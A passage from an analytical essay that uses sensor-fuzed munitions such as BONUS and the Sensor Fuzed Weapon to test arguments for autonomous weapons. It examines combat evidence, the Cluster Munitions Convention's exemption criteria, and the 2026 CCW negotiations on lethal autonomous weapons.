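If only a third of the vehicles are tanks, the same calculation gives about 69 per cent. The sensor is identical in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the mix of vehicles on the ground.

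States also disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Sari reports that Norway's military manual allows an attack if this is more likely than not, while France's requires "reasonable certainty". A 69 per cent chance would meet the Norwegian test but probably not the French one.

The two legal views lead to much the same conduct when a column is well observed. They differ more over how the sensor's error rate matters. Sari believes the sensor completes part of a legal duty, so its ability to reject lorries is part of the test of whether the commander complied. Under the ICRC's approach, the commander must instead take that ability into account before firing.

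The duty may also become more demanding as armies acquire better surveillance, because feasibility depends on what is reasonably available at the time. A gun crew in the 1990s might have had no way to inspect each vehicle in a distant column, but a crew with a drone overhead may be able to do so a minute before firing.

### How often do they hit what they should?

The earliest combat evidence in Jenzen-Jones's survey comes from Iraq in April 2003, when American and Kurdish forces advancing on Kirkuk met armoured vehicles, artillery, support vehicles and troops along a four-kilometre ridge. John Knight, an American air controller with the special forces there, called in 16 CBU-105s. He later said they had destroyed more in five minutes than 16 guided or unguided bombs of other types could have.

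Jenzen-Jones takes this account from material published by Textron, the manufacturer. Knight was there, so the testimony deserves some weight, but it includes no count of the vehicles destroyed. Without that count, nobody can work out what share of the 640 skeets carried by the sixteen bombs hit anything.

The SADARM figures are more useful. Torrence and Nicolle reported that American forces fired 108 shells in Iraq and destroyed 48 vehicles. Each shell carries two submunitions, so they destroyed one vehicle for every 4.5 submunitions fired. Some of the others may have searched empty ground, missed, damaged a vehicle without destroying it, or struck one already hit by another submunition. The totals do not separate these outcomes, so they measure the effect of the shells better than the accuracy of the sensors.

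BONUS and SMArt 155 had not seen combat when Jenzen-Jones wrote in 2021. Ukrainian forces have used both since 2022 against an army with many armoured vehicles, which is a more relevant test of the European shells than anything in Iraq. Footage of successful strikes can show that the shells work, but calculating a success rate would also require a record of the shells that hit nothing.

### How many fail to explode?

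Knight also credited the CBU-105 with a "zero dud rate". Jenzen-Jones rejects this, citing real-world use. Investigators photographed a failed SADARM submunition in Iraq in 2003, and a skeet was found near al-Amar in Yemen in 2015. A Russian sensor-fuzed submunition failed to function in Syria the same year. These cases disprove any claim of perfect reliability, but calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many submunitions were used.

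A failed submunition may be less dangerous than an ordinary dud. A skeet cannot arm itself until its canister has spun up and released it, so if the canister crashes intact, its four skeets should remain unarmed. Bomb-disposal specialists who had handled unexploded submunitions from the American weapon told Jenzen-Jones that the submunitions were "orders of magnitude safer" than other types. Safer remains are also easier for armed groups to collect. Jabhat al-Nusra, a jihadist group in Syria, issued a video on the value of reusing submunitions, including the Russian sensor-fuzed type.

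Duds endanger civilians who live on the land afterwards, but they are little evidence of how well the weapon selects targets, because a submunition with an excellent sensor can fail to explode and a working one can hit a civilian vehicle.

### How often do they hit the wrong vehicle?

Combat results could best test the reviewers' confidence on how often these weapons hit the wrong vehicles, but the Iraqi accounts help least on this question. Jenzen-Jones's survey doesn't count strikes on civilian or friendly vehicles. It rates older models as poor at discriminating between targets, but that rating relies on a 2009 publication by the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining and concerns what the weapons can do, not how often they have erred. A 1990 study that Jenzen-Jones cites found that early SADARM designs performed worse in bad weather and against cluttered backgrounds, which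 suggests that weather and background could also affect the error rate.

The attack near Kirkuk was a poor test of discrimination. By the published account, the ridge held Iraqi armour, guns, support vehicles and troops, and American forces wanted to hit all of them, so even a sensor that could not tell a tank from a lorry would have done well. The attack supports the reviewers' view that the munitions can be lawful when the user knows the area, but it provides no evidence of how they perform when military and civilian vehicles are mixed.

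The SADARM total includes 168 submunitions not credited with destroying a vehicle, and any of them could have hit something that nobody recorded. The 48 successes are also hard to interpret without knowing how the officers confirmed them. If soldiers counted wrecks from a distance, they could have counted a civilian lorry hit by mistake as a kill. To measure wrong strikes, investigators would need to inspect the vehicles that were hit and know how many civilian vehicles the sensors had passed over without firing.

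## Have states accepted it by treaty, and does that acceptance reach other weapons?

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter bomblets, but it exempts some sensor-fuzed munitions, partly because each of their submunitions detects its own target. This exemption is the closest states have come to accepting machine target selection in a treaty. But the negotiators were addressing a different problem, and the exemption gives little support to weapons that search for longer or over much more ground.

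### What the exemption requires

The treaty starts from a broad definition. A cluster munition is a conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. Article 2(2)(c) then excludes any munition that meets five conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to "detect and engage a single target object".
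- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, such as a battery that runs down for good.

The clause sets these conditions to avoid "indiscriminate area effects" and the risks from unexploded submunitions. The detection condition addresses the first, because a submunition that fires only at a detected object does not saturate the ground around it. The two electronic features address the second. Machine detection therefore counts in a weapon's favour, and a bomblet that explodes wherever it lands cannot qualify, even if its fuze is reliable.

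States settled the text in Dublin in May 2008. Germany, whose companies make SMArt 155, was among the states that wanted an exemption. The Cluster Munition Coalition, which campaigned for the ban, wanted any state seeking an exemption to prove first that its weapons would not cause the same harm. The United States did not join the treaty. In a statement that year, quoted by Jenzen-Jones, its Department of Defense argued that a blanket ban would leave armies relying on large numbers of single-warhead weapons, which could in some cases do more harm to civilians.

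The dispute behind the clause was about bomblets and duds. States did not begin talks on autonomous weapons under the CCW until 2014, so the clause is hard to read as their considered view of machines choosing targets. The treaty also omits what matters most in that debate, a standard for telling a tank from a civilian lorry. The submunition must detect a "target object", so one that reliably hit single lorries of any kind could meet all five conditions. The exemption does not authorise any attack, since the ordinary rules on targeting still apply.

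### Why BONUS passes and the American bomb fails

Jenzen-Jones applied the treaty's definition to five sensor-fuzed munitions.

| Munition | Submunitions | Weight of each | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BONUS Mk II | 2 | 6.5 kg | Exempt |
| SMArt 155 | 2 | 6–7 kg | Exempt |
| SADARM | 2 | 13.6 kg | Exempt |
| Sensor Fuzed Weapon | 40 | 3.4 kg | Banned |
| RBK-500 SPBE-D (Russian bomb) | 15 | 17.3 kg | Banned |

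All five meet the detection condition. The American bomb fails on other conditions because it has too many skeets and each is too light, and the Russian one because it has too many submunitions. States that have joined the treaty therefore may not use, make, stockpile or transfer the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, the weapon Scharre discusses, but the ban is not based on how its skeets pick targets.

The treaty can allow a submunition in one carrier and ban it in another. The Russian submunition also fits a rocket that holds only five, and Jenzen-Jones concludes that the treaty would not ban the rocket. An aerial bomb carrying ten BONUS submunitions would exceed the limit, although each would search and fire exactly as it does now. A single BLU-108 canister, dropped without the rest of the American bomb, would have few enough skeets but would still fail the weight requirement.

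Critics call the limits on number and weight arbitrary. Jenzen-Jones quotes the objection that "neither of these factors can be shown to avoid indiscriminate area effects" or to reduce the danger from duds. The treaty's criteria also don't include how accurately the carrier is delivered. The treaty bans the CBU-105 version of the American bomb, even though it is the most precisely delivered of the five weapons.

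The limit on number is easier to defend than the limit on weight. If a sensor has a fault, or a commander has misjudged what is in the area, a shell with two submunitions can hit at most two wrong vehicles, while a bomb with forty skeets can hit many more. But the limit applies to each munition, not to each attack, so the treaty would allow twenty BONUS shells to put forty submunitions over a target. Jenzen-Jones adds that firing more munitions to get the same effect gives more chances for inaccurate delivery and operator error. The weight limit may exclude cheap, crude bomblets, but it does not directly regulate the quality of the sensor.

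### The argument from precedent

People who cite sensor-fuzed munitions in defence of newer weapons rely on three premises:

1. Sensor-fuzed munitions already pick the object they strike, within limits that people set.
2. States accept this.
3. The new weapon is similar in the respects that made the old ones acceptable.

If all three are true, the fact that a machine picks the target is not enough reason to reject the new weapon.

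The first premise is sound, although the munition "picks" a target only by a yes-or-no test. The second is true of particular munitions, which several states have in service and the treaty exempts. It is much less clear exactly what those states have accepted. An army may be comfortable with BONUS because it searches for under four seconds, because it attacks tanks, or because nobody objected when the army bought the shell. Unless a state publishes its reasons, its decision to field a weapon doesn't show which features mattered.

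Most of the disagreement is therefore about the third premise. A hypothetical loitering munition with one warhead could spend an hour searching 50 square kilometres for tanks. It would search for 900 times as long as a BONUS submunition and cover roughly 1,560 times as much ground.

The area matters mainly because of what else is in it. Suppose, again hypothetically, that civilian vehicles are scattered at random, five to each square kilometre. The footprint of one BONUS submunition is 0.032 square kilometres, so the average number of civilian vehicles in each search area is:

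- BONUS footprint: 5 × 0.032 = 0.16
- Loitering munition's search box: 5 × 50 = 250

About 85 per cent of the footprints would contain no civilian vehicle at all. The search box would practically always contain a great many.

If both weapons had a sensor that mistook one civilian vehicle in five for a tank, the BONUS footprint would contain an average of 0.032 vehicles that the sensor would misidentify, or about one for every 31 submunitions fired. The search box would contain 50. The loitering munition has only one warhead, so it could attack only one of them, but it probably would unless it came across a tank first. To bring the search box's average down to the BONUS figure, the loitering munition's sensor would have to mistake no more than about one civilian vehicle in 7,800 for a tank.

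Real traffic is not random, because civilian vehicles gather on roads, as tanks often do, and many drivers flee a front line. Even a small footprint could be full of cars if it covered a busy junction, so no weapon's good record on civilian presence carries over to every use. But a commander can check a few fields for civilians just before firing, which is hardly possible for 50 square kilometres.

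A far better sensor could make up for the larger area. A camera with modern recognition software can use much more information than a skeet gets from heat and height. If realistic tests showed a low enough error rate, the loitering munition might be no more dangerous to civilians than BONUS. But the case for it would depend on those tests. The history of sensor-fuzed munitions would add little, because their small footprint protects civilians even when the sensor is mediocre.

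The newer weapon can have the advantage of making fewer strikes, since a munition with one warhead hits one target while a Sensor Fuzed Weapon can hit dozens. This advantage disappears if an army launches a hundred loitering munitions at once.

New designs can easily differ from existing ones in the type of target they attack. The five munitions in the table search for vehicles, so they are a poor precedent for a weapon that searches for people, who may be wounded or trying to surrender. Textron developed a version of its bomb for use at sea, and Jenzen-Jones describes the state of US interest in sensor-fuzed munitions for use against people as unclear. A version for either use could attack different targets even if its search lasted no longer and covered no more area than before.

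Predictability is harder to measure. The maker of BONUS can state which shapes and levels of heat will trigger it, and a user can then work out which local vehicles are at risk. The maker of software trained on images may be unable to specify its triggers in this way. The software could make fewer mistakes on average but still make some that neither its maker nor its user would have expected. A commander can't plan around such mistakes in the way they can plan around a known weakness, for example by keeping the weapon away from a road used by large lorries.

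### Opposite lessons from the same weapons

Governments that want to keep their freedom of action tend to resist rules that would cover weapons already in service. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated its own interpretation of the expert group's report before joining the consensus on it in September 2026. It said that references to human control should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It also understood the text to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had authorised beforehand.

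Some reading like this is needed to allow sensor-fuzed munitions, since nobody controls a submunition after release. But Türkiye's wording sets no limit on how broad the parameters may be, so it would also cover the hypothetical loitering munition, whose user has authorised a search of 50 square kilometres.

The United States argued similarly in a working paper of 4 November 2026 that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if forces use them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The Japanese report 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) describes the paper. Sensor-fuzed munitions give some support to the claim about civilians where a few shells replace a barrage. They give less support to the claim about legal limits, because the features that help protect civilians are themselves limits, which an army could drop from its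 next weapon.

Richard Moyes of Article 36 wants rules to require such limits. Under his approach, sensor-fuzed munitions are a model of restraint rather than an argument against regulation.

The ICRC proposes limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, arguing that these are less likely to be civilian when the weapon strikes. A civilian bus carrying soldiers can be a lawful target but may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon finds it, while a tank would still be a military object. The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that people themselves trigger, or whose target profile represents a person.

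A BONUS shell fired at tanks would fit both proposals. A munition whose target profile also includes trucks is a harder case, because many trucks are military only while an army is using them. The ICRC's rule could therefore restrict some uses of the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, even though people cite that weapon as already accepted.

International relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that developing and using weapons can change how much human control people consider appropriate, without any open decision to change it. On this view, a weapon's decades of service do not show that states considered its level of human control and approved it. Each new weapon may seem a small step from the last, even when the total change is large.

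### The limits in the 2026 texts

The GGE on LAWS draft that states used in March 2026 contained many of the limits that sensor-fuzed munitions already have. It called on states to restrict the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake autonomously. It would also have kept the weapon within "a defined perimeter", restricted it to military objects, and barred it from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including through real-time learning, without human intervention.

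BONUS fits this list well. Its search is short, its perimeter is a circle 200 metres across, each submunition strikes once, and nothing in it learns. Nobody can call it back, but the draft accepted a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism as an alternative to timely deactivation by a person. The hypothetical loitering munition could satisfy the same wording, since 50 square kilometres is a defined perimeter and an hour is a limited duration. The draft listed what to limit but gave no numbers, whereas the cluster munitions treaty gives precise numbers that have little to do with target selection.

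The draft also allowed for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems" from its definition. States could use this to exempt munitions like BONUS, as the negotiators did in 2008. An exemption based on footprint and search time would match the reasons for accepting these weapons more closely than one based on weight.

The group adopted its final elements by consensus on 4 September. 日本時事新聞 reports that they call for suitable limits on the scale of an operation, the types of target, the duration and the area, and for a means of stopping or disabling the weapon where feasible. By then the text had lost a limit that the ICRC particularly wanted, which restricted these weapons to military objectives by nature. The ICRC had objected in August that the draft report no longer included it. Sensor-fuzed munitions are easiest to defend partly because they attack tanks, which are military objectives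 by nature, so as a precedent they give little support to states that want to drop the restriction.

The adopted definition also makes it harder to compare weapons. It covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated, and argues that the new wording could cover a much looser network of sensors, software and weapons whose parts change from one attack to the next.

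A drone that searched a province and released skeets over any tanks it found would be one such combination. Anyone who cites sensor-fuzed munitions as a precedent for it would have to compare the whole system, not just the skeet, with the old combination of bomb and pilot.

### What the review conference decided

When the convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, a majority of its parties were already willing to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) had counted 76 such states, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. In October, a UN General Assembly committee had voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge the parties towards negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against.

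The conference works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a new protocol, with a draft due in 2027. The United States wanted a non-binding document and a first version by the end of 2029. The conference instead endorsed the September elements and told the expert group to draft an instrument by 2028 "without prejudging its nature", which leaves open whether the result will bind anyone. 日本時事新聞 notes that the decision does not use the word "negotiate".

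The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while campaigners accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The new mandate goes further than the old one, which only allowed the group to formulate elements of an instrument. The group meets again on 1 March 2027, and its 2028 report must recommend whether states should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol.
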